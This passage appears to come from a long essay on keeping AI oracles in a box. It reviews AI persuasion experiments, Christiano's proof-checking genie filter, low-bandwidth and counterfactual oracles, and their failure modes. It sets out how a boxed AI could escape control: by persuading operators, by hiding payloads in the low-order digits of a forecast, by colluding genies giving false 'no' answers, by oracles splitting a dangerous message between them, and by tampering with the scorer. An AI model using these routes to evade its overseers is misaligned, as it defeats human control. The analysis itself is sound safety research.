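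It is hard to tell whether the game makes release too easy or too hard. A gatekeeper who gives in loses $20, while a real operator who gives in might lose everything, and a real operator could walk away from the terminal or ask a colleague. But the person playing the AI is only human and has a couple of hours. The wins do refute the claim that a person who has firmly resolved to say no will always keep saying it. We can learn little from them about hidden payloads, since every gatekeeper knew that the other player was trying to get out.

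### Open persuasion, measured

Larger experiments with real AI systems have since replaced some of this guesswork. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. They were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

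The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who picked the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. The AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary members of the public by 8.2. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

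Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. The coaching didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. Unrestricted, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters needed about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable factual claims in an average conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and across all the groups this number predicted persuasive effect very well.

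Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, which may be the most worrying detail for people who read a boxed AI's output. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was also almost unrelated to how much of what they read was inaccurate. Checking every fact in an answer would be worth doing, but it would not remove the persuasion, because a long enough series of true statements can also push readers in one direction.

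The fourth experiment tested behaviour. After a conversation with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21. A pound is a small sum, and most people already approve of giving to a children's charity, so this is very different from persuading an operator to break a rule. The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants from the policy experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. There was no detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. This fading is less reassuring if the AI needs the operator to act only once.

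Other work supports this conclusion. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. They found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and that some models were clearly more persuasive than others. But all these studies tested open argument in conversations set up for the purpose, whereas a payload has to go unnoticed.

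### Hidden persuasion, measured

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested influence that users weren't supposed to notice. They built their own chatbot service and had American voters use it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks. They instructed one group's chatbot to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, but only in passing, when the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

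Eight weeks of hidden argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation shifted it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues estimated that in a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden argument would move 1% of the vote and the open conversation 21%. The 1% estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6% to 3.7%.

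This was largely because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the hidden-argument group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added features to the service to encourage talk about economics. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open-argument group. But rarity can't fully explain the result. The estimated effect on people who did receive the argument was only 0.068 standard deviations, and participants whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances to raise the subject changed their views no more than the rest.

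This is good evidence that slipping brief asides into unrelated conversations is a poor way to change public opinion, at least with the two models in the study (DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5) following a written instruction. Velez and colleagues chose a topic on which they expected opinions to shift easily, so asides on a more divisive topic would probably have changed opinions even less.

It is weaker evidence about secrecy itself, because the hidden and open arguments differed in several other ways. The open one was longer and stayed on the subject. The researchers also measured its effect immediately, while most of the hidden arguments were days or weeks old by the final survey, and Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up shows how much persuasion can fade. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot told either to be balanced or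 to present social media favourably. The favourable version shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the hidden asides, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. So a slant can have more effect when the user has come to talk about its subject.

That is the normal situation for an oracle. Its operators choose the subject, read the answer carefully and may well act on it. If they ask which design to build, the AI can use its answer to steer them toward a particular one. It might also need to persuade only one person once, and an average effect across thousands of voters is little evidence of how far an AI that picked the right time could sway the most susceptible of them.

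Participants in the hidden-argument group were more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and were less willing to keep using it. But the differences were only about 0.12 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, and the researchers detected them by comparison with a large control group that used the unmodified chatbot. The operators of a single oracle would have no such group, and no individual could spot a difference that small by reading.

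We don't know whether a much stronger system would do better. The chatbots in the study were following someone else's deliberately cautious instruction, and developers had not trained them for hidden persuasion. There is some reason to expect that concealment would make a stronger system less persuasive too. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over people came largely from the number of claims it made. Many claims would be hard to hide in an aside about basic income, though easy to hide in a forty-page engineering report that the operators asked for.

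## The view that output can be cut down to the bare answer

If an AI's operators only want to know which of two bridges will last longer, they could make it reply "1" or "2" and throw away everything else. A forty-page report would give it far more room than it needs. People who favour this approach think a channel can be narrow enough to be safe and still be useful. Operators can narrow it by removing every choice that the question leaves open, or by writing a short list of harmless answers in advance and letting the AI pick from it.

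### A filter that reports only yes or no

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano proposed taking away his hostile genie's choice among correct answers. The genie cares even more about escaping destruction than about destroying civilisation. If freed, it goes to another world, where it can't affect ours, and its owner can conjure up new genies at will. The owner asks for a proof of a theorem. The genie gives its proof to the filter, which checks it, withholds it and tells the owner only whether it was valid.

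The genie might still send a signal by answering early or late. To prevent this, the filter accepts messages only during a fixed period, such as the first ten minutes, and always reports when that period ends.

The owner gets a single bit, which the genie only partly controls. The genie can't cause a false "yes" because the filter requires a valid proof, and a genie without one gets a "no" whatever it does. Its only choice is whether to withhold a proof it has found, and the owner discourages this by destroying every genie that gets a "no".

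A standard trick recovers the whole proof from replies that show only that a proof exists. A computer stores a proof as a string of 0s and 1s. The owner asks one genie for a proof one digit long, the next for a proof two digits long, and so on until the filter reports a "yes". The owner then uses further genies to work out the digits from left to right.

Suppose a theorem's shortest proofs are four digits long, and there are exactly three of them: 0110, 0111 and 1100. If every genie does its best, eight questions are enough.

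| Genie | The owner asks for a proof that | Filter's report | Proof so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | has one digit | no | |
| 2 | has two digits | no | |
| 3 | has three digits | no | |
| 4 | has four digits | yes | four digits |
| 5 | has four digits and begins with 0 | yes | 0 |
| 6 | has four digits and begins with 00 | no | 01 |
| 7 | has four digits and begins with 010 | no | 011 |
| 8 | is 0110 | yes | 0110 |

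The owner gets the shortest proof the genies can find or, if several are equally short, the alphabetically first of them. Here that rule selected 0110, so no genie picked it. A genie that handed over its proof directly could have picked any of the three, and its choice would have carried log2 3, or about 1.6, hidden bits.

The procedure takes two questions per bit. A proof a trillion digits long would need two trillion questions, which at ten minutes each would take about 38 million years. Christiano also sketches a faster version that needs about 80 questions, or a little over 13 hours. About 40 of them find the length by halving the range of possible lengths each time. The others narrow down the proofs of that length. The owner adds random conditions, each met by half of all possible strings. If there are N proofs, k conditions leave about N/2^k of them, and a second halving search finds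 a k that leaves only about one. The last genie then gives a complete proof, which the filter lets through because no other proof the genie could offer would meet the conditions.

In the small example, requiring the first and last digits to differ leaves 0111 and 1100. Also requiring the first digit to be 1 leaves only 1100. The faster version therefore gives the owner a random proof instead of the alphabetically first one, but the genie still hasn't chosen the proof the owner gets.

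All this assumes that the filter is secure, even though it processes the genie's whole message. One commenter argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes such a filter impossible. That theorem shows that some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof, which is a problem for a program that searches for proofs but not for one that only checks a finished proof. Ordinary programming errors are a more realistic worry. Another commenter put the error rate of very good software at about one per 10,000 lines. At that rate, a 300-line checker would have about a 3% chance of containing an error, and a genie would have good reason to look for it.

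### How withheld answers bring the choice back

Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, asked why the owner needs such an elaborate procedure. If the threat of destruction makes the genies honest, the owner could ask for the shortest proof in plain English. Christiano replied that you can punish a lie only if you can recognise one. The filter only requires every genie to prefer a "yes" to a "no", so nobody has to recognise lies.

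The procedure fails if some genies accept destruction to help the others. Suppose that 1100 contains a payload and the genies want the owner to end up with it. Genie 5 knows of 0110 and 0111 but gives neither to the filter, so the owner concludes that the proof begins with 1. The owner then asks for proofs beginning with 10 (no), 110 (yes) and 1100 (yes). Those three reports are honest, and the owner ends up with the payload.

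So one false "no" restores the choice that the procedure was meant to remove. The owner can't tell it from an honest "no", because a genie that hides a proof looks the same as one that couldn't find any. With four binary digits, the owner could catch the trick by testing all sixteen strings, but a proof of realistic length has far too many possible strings to test.

Longer proofs would require more sacrifices. If the shortest proof has 10,000 digits and the shortest one with a payload has 10,500, then 500 genies must hold back proofs before the owner asks about the first digit. They must also aim for the same payload without discussing it. One commenter suggested they could all settle on something obvious, such as the alphabetically first proof that contains a harmful message.

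Christiano at first saw no reason for any genie to volunteer, since nothing later genies did would make up for its own destruction. In 2012, Wei Dai asked him whether he still believed this in light of *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, a thought experiment Dai had posted.

In the thought experiment, you are a machine that wants only paperclips. A perfectly reliable being tells you that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and that it has therefore put you in charge of a universe that can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If the digit had been even, it would have put a staple-making machine in charge of a universe that could produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples. The staple-maker now asks you to hand over control. It argues that you would both have agreed to swap universes before you knew the digit, because swapping would have given you a 50% chance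 of 10^20 paperclips instead of a 50% chance of 10^10. Commenters disagreed about whether you should keep a bargain that you never made but would have made before knowing the digit. One who first defended refusing ended up unsure what the right decision was.

Dai argued that the genies might make a similar bargain. Before a genie starts work, it doesn't know whether it will find a proof. It might commit then to a plan that benefits the genies as a group, and stick to it even if it turns out to be the genie that has to be destroyed.

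The small example shows how tempting this could be. If all the genies are honest, numbers 4, 5 and 8 go free. If genie 5 holds back its proofs, numbers 4, 7 and 8 go free. A genie that doesn't yet know its number has a three in eight chance of release under either plan, but only the dishonest plan delivers the payload. Only genie 5 is worse off under that plan, because it gives up its release.

The commenter cousin_it had raised a related worry in 2010, that boxed AIs might conspire even if nobody told them about each other. An AI that gave some weight to every computable hypothesis about the outside world could work out which worlds were likely to contain an AI like itself. From its own program, it could perhaps infer that people run many AIs in boxes. Someone replied that an AI with infinite memory and time might manage this, but that such an AI was a poor guide to what a real superintelligence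 could do.

Christiano eventually added a note to his post saying "This scheme doesn't work at all" and credited Dai and cousin_it. An earlier note had conceded only that nobody knew how to prove any statement of the form "a rational agent will do X". For example, an AI that wanted its owner to press a reward button might refrain from earning the reward because it feared that it was in a simulation and that its real reward depended on restraint.

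These objections remove the guarantee, but they don't show that real AI systems would sacrifice themselves for one another. Whether they would depends on an unsettled question about rational choice and on what the systems care about. But Christiano wanted a method that would be safe even with a genie that hates us, so an unproved assumption about the genie's behaviour is a serious gap.

One proposed repair is to ask a single genie for a proof and a second proof that no shorter one exists. The filter would check both and release only the first. If exactly one proof has the minimum length, a false "no" could deny the owner an answer but could not change which proof is released. Christiano doubted that even a very intelligent genie could prove that its proof of a hard theorem was the shortest. The obvious method is to test every shorter string, and for a proof of just 100 bits there are about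 2^100 of them.

*pivotal acts using an unaligned agi*, a later post, tries to make false "no" replies impossible with interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a powerful but untrustworthy prover and uses secret random choices to detect false claims. Suppose you are colour-blind and a friend claims that two balls have different colours. You put the balls behind your back, decide at random whether to swap them, then show them again and ask your friend whether you swapped them. If the colours were the same, your friend could only guess, and would have about a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row. Computer scientists have proved that a fast checker can use exchanges like this to verify the answer to any yes-or-no problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. These answers include the claim that no proof begins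 with 0.

With such a checker, the box can release a correct "yes", a correct "no" or nothing. The AI can no longer lie, but it can still withhold an answer, and its operators can't rule out that it genuinely failed to find one. By choosing which questions to leave unanswered, it might lead them towards other questions and eventually towards a plan that suits it. The post calls this "a potentially fatal obstacle". It suggests that operators could decide in advance which question to ask after each possible reply, or try several AIs on problems of varying difficulty to see which ones seem to be holding back. But people may not be able to devise a fixed strategy that still gets them what they need, and comparing AIs works only if people can judge how hard each problem is.

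These schemes also require people to specify what they want so exactly that a machine can recognise it. That is possible for a theorem and for some software. But a filter that outputs "yes" is little help to a mathematician who doesn't yet know which theorem to prove, and an investor can't use a proof checker to find out which company will do well next week.

### A short list of safe answers

The low-bandwidth oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke can handle questions like the investor's. Its operators list answers they are confident are harmless, and the oracle can only pick one. The shortest useful list is "yes" and "no". If the operators want the oracle to write freely, they can instead estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. Lampson's restricted bill limits a leak in much the same way, but the oracle's limits are meant to keep out any answer that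 would lead people to release it.

Nobody needs to be able to check the answer when it arrives, because events will show how good it was. Suppose the list contains 1,000 companies and the operators want the one whose shares will rise most over the next week. They read the answer, act on it and wait. At the end of the week, they give the oracle a reward of:

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

Here |L| is the number of companies on the list and r(o) is the rank of the company the oracle picked. The oracle gets a reward of 1 for picking the best performer, about 0.99 for the tenth best and 0 for the worst.

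The answers to some questions have no obvious score. If the operators want to know which research project to fund, they can fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. In *Contest*, his 2019 online competition for good questions to put to oracles, Armstrong suggested doing this with a list of a million AI safety projects, so that the oracle's choice would amount to about 20 bits.

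Because people see the answer before they know the result, the oracle may be able to make its own prediction come true. If it names an obscure company and investors believe it, they will push up the company's share price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. The worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

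The oracle must also care only about the reward for its next answer. If it cares about what happens after many questions, it could give a series of answers that are individually safe but dangerous together. Two oracles can create the same danger even if each answers only once. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the operators are sure that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5.

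Suppose that only one of the 1,024 possible ten-bit messages, 1001100101, is dangerous. The first oracle sends 10011 and the second sends 00101. Each is one of the 32 possible five-bit messages, all of which are safe. When the operators put the halves together, they read the dangerous message. In the model, it leads them to release both oracles, which is worth more to the oracles than any reward for a correct answer.

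Unlike genie 5, neither oracle has to sacrifice anything for this. But the oracles have to predict each other, and if there were several dangerous messages, they could fail by sending halves of different ones.

The operators can prevent this if they can check the first half by itself. They run the first oracle, check its five bits, reward it and shut it down before starting the second. An oracle that has already received its final reward has nothing to gain from a later release. If the operators can judge only the complete answer, they shouldn't split the question.

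The same rule helps explain what went wrong with Christiano's filter, which also builds a long answer out of short ones. The filter verifies every "yes" before the owner moves on, but it can't verify a "no", so the genies regain their influence through the "no" answers.

Developers can easily write a rule that rewards a single answer, but it is much harder to know that the trained system has no other goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) aims to avoid creating a system with preferences at all. It describes an AI that receives a statement and returns only the probability that the statement is true. A surrounding program withholds the answer if the predicted harm from giving it is too high. Developers would train the predictor on a fixed body of data and never reward it for what happened after people used its predictions.

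Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect such patterns to be very rare among all possible predictors, and training doesn't directly encourage them. From these and other assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They state requirements for preparing the data but don't provide a finished method. They also don't cover honest mistakes or people misusing honest answers.

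A probability is also a narrow answer only if it is rounded coarsely. A whole percentage has 101 possible values, so it carries fewer than 7 bits, while a probability printed to twelve decimal places can carry about 40.

### How many bits are safe

Armstrong and O'Rourke use 5 bits only as an example, and nobody has a good way to measure the real limit. In an online exchange about an encrypted box, one participant guessed that 2^16 bits might be too few to persuade anyone to open it. The box's developer disagreed, because 2^16 bits can hold 8,192 characters of ordinary computer text, or several pages. The developer thought that even 256 bits would be too many if people outside studied them closely. That is enough for a 32-character threat such as "Release me or the dam will fail."

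Experiments don't settle the matter. In the persuasion studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI was less persuasive when the researchers limited its replies to roughly the debaters' length and speed. But the debaters wrote about 54 words per reply, or some 2,500 bits as ordinary text, so these results provide little evidence about messages ten or a hundred times shorter.

One entrant in Armstrong's contest proposed asking the oracle how few bits a malevolent oracle would need to do significant harm, hoping the answer would give an upper limit on the length of safe messages. But a malevolent oracle would have good reason to overstate the number.

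A limit on each answer also has to account for the number of answers. At one bit every ten minutes, an AI could send 256 bits in less than two days and 2^16 bits in about 15 months. Operators who choose all their questions in advance make it harder for the AI to build up a message, because it can't influence what they ask next, but the total number of bits still grows with each answer.

A simple calculation shows what a limit on bits can achieve. As before, let H(o) be the expected harm of an answer o, including whatever people do in response to it, and count harm from zero upwards. Let H̄ be the average of H(o) over the whole list L. The expected harms of all the answers add up to |L| × H̄, and none of them is negative, so for every answer:

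H(o) ≤ |L| × H̄

An AI that can send n bits has 2^n answers to choose from, so the expected harm from its choice is at most 2^n times the expected harm from picking one of those answers at random.

If a random answer from a list of 32 has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, even the worst answer on the list has at most a 32 in a million chance. A 40-bit answer comes from a list of about a trillion, so the same calculation no longer limits the risk. If a random answer has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, a single bit could raise it to 20%. A safe number of bits therefore depends on what people will do with the answer.

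In one of Armstrong's sample questions, the oracle predicts which of his friends will surprise him most in the next two weeks. He considered this low-risk because he had so few friends that the choice gave the AI only "three bits or so of optimisation power", and because none of them was particularly important to the world. The second reason matters at least as much as the first, because even a one-bit answer could flood a valley if the operators of a dam were asking whether to open the floodgates.

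*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, from June 2020, announced two joint winners for the low-bandwidth oracle. In one winning idea, the oracle criticises a plan for building a safe AI. People list possible lines of criticism, the oracle picks one, and they spend some time on that one and on another picked at random. They reward the oracle if its choice proves more useful. A hostile oracle could waste their time or draw their attention away from a fatal flaw, but they might have missed the flaw even without the oracle.

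Wei Dai's winning idea was to ask an oracle where to find evidence of the most serious crime that anyone is committing or planning. The answer would be a place on Earth and somewhere to look, such as a basement or a browser history. This is a surprisingly wide channel for a low-bandwidth oracle. If the coordinates pick out a ten-metre square of land, there are about 1.5 trillion possible answers, or some 40 bits. The answer also sends investigators to search a particular person's home. As a safeguard, Dai proposed searching only the named place at first and going further only if it contained enough evidence, but an oracle could still choose whom to put under suspicion.

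Decisions with very high stakes are dangerous even if an oracle can only choose from a short list. Dai also suggested letting an oracle choose the best course of action from a list that people had written, and rewarding it later according to how well things went. A commenter pointed out that this could fail if a hostile AI were about to arise elsewhere and would give the oracle the maximum reward if it took over. If one of the listed actions would stop that AI, the oracle would have a reason to recommend a different one. It wouldn't need to send a hidden message, because it could help the hostile AI through its choice from the list.

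Even a truthful answer can do harm if someone misuses it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) considers an AI that advises a defender against an attacker. If the advice tells the defender enough to sabotage the attacker first, the two swap roles, and it is no longer obvious which of them the AI should help. Even a one-bit answer, such as "yes, they are preparing to attack", could have this effect.

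Narrowing the channel also gives no protection if most correct answers are harmful. Christiano raises the possibility that almost all cures for cancer would also wipe out humanity. If only one acceptable cure in a million is that deadly, a hostile genie with a free choice would pick it, while a random choice would reduce the risk to one in a million. If nine in ten are deadly, a random choice reduces the risk only to 90%. The owner could add more conditions, such as requiring that patients still have healthy livers five years later, but each condition protects only against a danger somebody has thought of.

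## The view that answers can be chosen as if nobody will read them

One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs restricts an oracle to a short list of safe answers. The other allows answers of any length but changes what the oracle can gain from them. They introduce it with a simpler oracle, which its operators switch off as soon as it has answered, before anyone sees the answer. This oracle can't gain anything from a manipulative answer, because its run ends before the answer could influence anybody. But it can't gain anything from a correct answer either, so Armstrong and O'Rourke call the system "totally useless".

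A sealed box is useless because no information gets out. The operators of the switched-off oracle do receive its whole answer, which could be as long as a book, but they have no reason to believe any of it, just as a teacher has no reason to trust a student's answers on an exam given after the final grades are in.

Unlike in the sealed box, the output here may greatly affect the world, but it doesn't affect the oracle's reward. All outputs are therefore tied on reward, and the oracle is free to choose any of them. It has no incentive to pick a harmful answer or to avoid one, and the slightest other preference would break the tie.

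### Rare answers that only a machine scores

The counterfactual oracle is meant to have a reason to be right but still no reason to manipulate. Suppose the operators ask about a quantity F, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle answers with a number o. A random draw then decides what happens to the answer. Usually the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards. Occasionally, with a small probability ε, there is an erasure event, E. Nobody ever reads the answer in that case. An automatic system stores it, waits for the company to report its profit, and rewards the oracle according to how close it came. The reward is:

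R = I_E S(F, o)

I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't. S is a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected score is highest when the forecaster reports the expected value of F. A common one is −(F − o)², the negative squared error. If the profit is equally likely to be 4 or 10, the expected score is −9 for a forecast of 7 and −10 for a forecast of 8.

An oracle that maximizes its reward can ignore every run in which people read its answer, because it gets zero in all of them. Its best answer is therefore E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the forecast. An unread forecast can't affect the profit, so the oracle can't improve its score by pushing the profit towards its forecast. It has to answer before the draw, so although people normally read the forecast, the oracle chooses it as if nobody will.

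Squared error is one of many proper scoring rules. The formula g(o) + (F − o)g′(o) gives a proper scoring rule for any strictly convex function g (a function whose graph curves upwards everywhere). If g is also increasing, operators can ask the oracle which outcome is most likely and how likely it is. With g(o) = o², naming an outcome with a 50% chance and reporting that chance correctly scores 0.25 on average, while doing the same for an outcome with a 30% chance scores 0.09, so the oracle names the likelier outcome. Operators can also ask many questions in one run and add up the scores.

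Nobody reads an erased answer, but a machine compares it with the facts. The answer earns the oracle a reward and gives the operators a reason to trust the answers they do read. It is therefore useful to both the oracle and the operators, even though the machine passes none of its content on to anybody.

### The price of a hidden message

Let m be E(F | E), the best answer, and let v be the variance of F in erased runs, which measures how uncertain the profit is. With squared error, the expected reward for an answer o is:

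E(R) = −ε (v + (o − m)²)

If the oracle moves its answer away from m by an amount d, it adds εd² to its expected loss, which is very little when d is small. Suppose the oracle forecasts a profit in millions of dollars, its typical error is 10 (so v is 100), and one run in a hundred ends in erasure (so ε is 0.01). It prints the forecast to twelve decimal places and uses the last nine for a message. Those nine digits have a billion possible values, so they can carry almost 30 bits, and replacing them moves the forecast by less than 0.001. This adds less than 0.01 × 0.001², or one hundred-millionth, to an expected loss that is already εv = 1 because the profit is uncertain. Forty forecasts in the same run could carry about 1,200 bits, or 150 characters of ordinary text.

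Using another scoring rule would change little. Answering o instead of m lowers the expected score by ε times g(m) − g(o) − (m − o)g′(o), which is the gap at m between the graph of g and its tangent at o. For any smooth g this gap shrinks roughly with the square of d, so small departures always lower the expected score only slightly.

The design's safety therefore depends on the oracle having no motive to hide a payload, since the answer has room for one. In principle, exactly one answer is best, and an oracle that cares only about this reward will give that answer rather than lose even a hundred-millionth. But any other interest worth more to the oracle than a hundred-millionth would be enough reason to use those nine digits for a payload. Operators could sensibly round the forecast to the nearest million and lose almost nothing, but they would then be relying partly on a narrow channel,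 as with the low-bandwidth oracle.

The oracle must also be unable to influence the random draw. A squared-error score is never above zero, so an oracle that could rig the draw would prefer people to read every answer.

### Twenty-six fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the reward on a simple neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, which had to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. In erased runs, the companies' profits were 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. When the public saw the forecast, it partly came true, and the company made 70% of what it would have made otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 and the oracle forecast 6, the company made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

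The network learned only from the erased runs. Its error fell to zero in those runs but not in the others, and more training would not have helped. A network that has learned its task perfectly forecasts 6 for that company, and publication then makes the profit 30% higher than the forecast. To be right after publication, it would have to forecast 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. If the operators ask about all 26 companies equally often, the perfectly trained network's average squared error after publication is about 19.

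The reward teaches a network to answer the question about erased runs. The experiment doesn't test whether the reward prevents manipulation, because this network could only print a number and had no information about its readers.

A forecast that publication makes false can still be useful. If an oracle forecasts that a dam will fail if nobody reads the forecast, the engineers who read it will repair the dam and prevent the failure. But people often want to know what will happen once they have the answer. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that "assuming I never learn this answer" is plainly false for anyone who has just read the answer, so the oracle has described a situation the reader is not in.

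An alternative is to ask for a forecast that will still be right after publication, but there may be several such forecasts. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will see the answer too. If the oracle forecasts 10%, the startup gets little money or effort, and the forecast is correct. A forecast of 90% would also be correct. An oracle that picks one of these numbers is choosing the startup's chances, and it could learn to pick whichever suits it. The counterfactual oracle avoids this by ruling out self-fulfilling answers.

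Heitzig proposes a way to keep the influence and remove the choice, which is to have the oracle report a set of values fixed by a rule. Let f(C) be the probability of success if the oracle reports the set C. The oracle must report the smallest set for which:

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

Readers may narrow the answer to any smaller set C′ and act on that. The rule requires C to contain all the values that such readings would bring about, and no others. The empty set counts as a reading and stands for no answer, so C always includes the counterfactual forecast. For simple questions, Heitzig expands the set to a range. For the company above, the rule would give a range from 6 to 10.5, provided people respond to a range as they would to some number inside it. This answer is honest but much less precise, and the developers still have to make sure the oracle follows the rule.

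### Questions the design can't handle

An oracle has a reason to answer a question well only if a machine can score the answer in an erased run. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is useful only if somebody still tests the treatment after an erasure and gives the scorer the result. Likewise, operators who ask what would happen if they opened a floodgate must be prepared to open it after an erasure, without having seen the answer. This rules out many of the questions on which people most want advice.

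Learning can also be slow. If a network needs 5,000 scored answers and one run in a hundred ends in erasure, it needs about half a million questions. More frequent erasures would speed this up, but the operators would lose more answers.

Operators whose answer has been erased will be tempted to ask again, but Armstrong and O'Rourke say they must not put the same question to a second oracle. If the first oracle predicts they will, its best answer is a forecast for a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. This restores the influence that the erasure was meant to remove.

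One reader of *Oracle paper*, the post in which Armstrong announced the work, suggested having the oracle assume that nobody would read any of its future answers either. Armstrong replied that an oracle expecting n questions would then base all its answers on an event with probability εⁿ, where ε is the chance that a given answer is erased. If ε is one in a hundred and the oracle expects three questions, that probability is one in a million. He added that a user who lost every answer would probably act very frustrated, and the oracle would be forecasting a world with that user in it. He preferred to make erasures rarer.

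A ban on repeated questions may be hard to keep. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes expect that operators who want an answer will rephrase the question or split it into parts. The answers would be related, so what people learn from one could affect the outcome used to score another.

### From a reward to a trained system

Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument is about an oracle whose goal is already the reward they define, but developers can only adjust a neural network until it scores well and hope that it has learned what they intended. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restates the design in terms of training. An erased run is a training example, any other run is ordinary use, and training continues as long as people use the system. The system must isolate an answer until it has been scored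 so that the answer can't affect the outcome. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, found that the method doesn't need a reward and would also work for a system that only predicts the next item in a sequence.

Christiano had described the same arrangement in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Ordinary training data differ from the cases a system handles later, and the system may behave differently if it detects the difference. Here a draw decides whether the system is in training only after it has answered, so it can't detect this beforehand. A system that behaves well in training should therefore behave equally well in use.

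This is a real advantage, but it offers little protection against rare failures. Suppose the oracle gives a dangerous answer to one question in 10,000, and one answer in a hundred is erased. Over a million questions, it gives about a hundred dangerous answers. On average, one of them is erased and goes to the scorer, and people read the other 99. The scorer might not flag the erased one, since it checks only how close the forecast was.

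Dai's post originally said that the oracle could not cheat the scorer, because the scorer only measures the distance between two numbers. The researcher Alex Turner objected in the comments that the scorer is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle. He argued that if the plan is to make the scorer very hard to hack, the operators have the same problem as with any box, because they are still running a system that looks for ways to hurt them. Dai replied that storing the answer and scoring it with a simple subtraction seemed much less risky than letting the answer out before scoring it.

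Dai then identified a deeper difficulty. Training might produce a network that tries to make its forecast match the real profit, or one that tries to make the scorer print a good score. The two behave identically until one of them can tamper with the scorer, so developers can't distinguish them by scores alone. Even the first kind could get a perfect match by breaking out of its box and changing the profit to fit its forecast. Dai concluded that developers need a network that tries to be accurate while pretending that it has no influence on the outcome, "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

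As with the low-bandwidth oracle, the reward must also stop at the end of each run. One commenter on *Oracle paper* imagined an oracle that answers every question with the same manipulative message. The commenter argued that however often the system erases the message, somebody will eventually read it and release the oracle. Armstrong replied that an oracle rewarded only for the current run gains nothing from a message being read in a later one. The commenter asked whether he was just assuming that the AI would behave well. Armstrong answered that the designers choose the reward, so they can in theory confine it to one run and train the oracle accordingly.

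Whether an oracle cares only about the current run depends largely on how developers train it. A commenter on Dai's post described a method that scrambles the network completely whenever it fails and leaves it alone whenever it succeeds. Each decision depends on only one run, but after a long time the surviving network will probably be one that keeps succeeding, perhaps because it arranges easy questions for itself. Christiano replied that most methods in common use are known to optimize each run separately, at least roughly. Another participant thought that a far-sighted network might arise anyway if it happened to be simpler than a short-sighted one. Rubi and Johannes consider short-sightedness a plausible default but say that developers can't guarantee it or test for it with current methods. An oracle that cared even slightly about later runs might include a payload, giving up a hundred-millionth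 of its reward in the current run to improve its prospects.

### Other oracles and later AIs

Erasing one oracle's answer doesn't stop people from reading another's. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each build a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as if nobody will see its own forecast, while still accounting for the fact that people will see the other company's.

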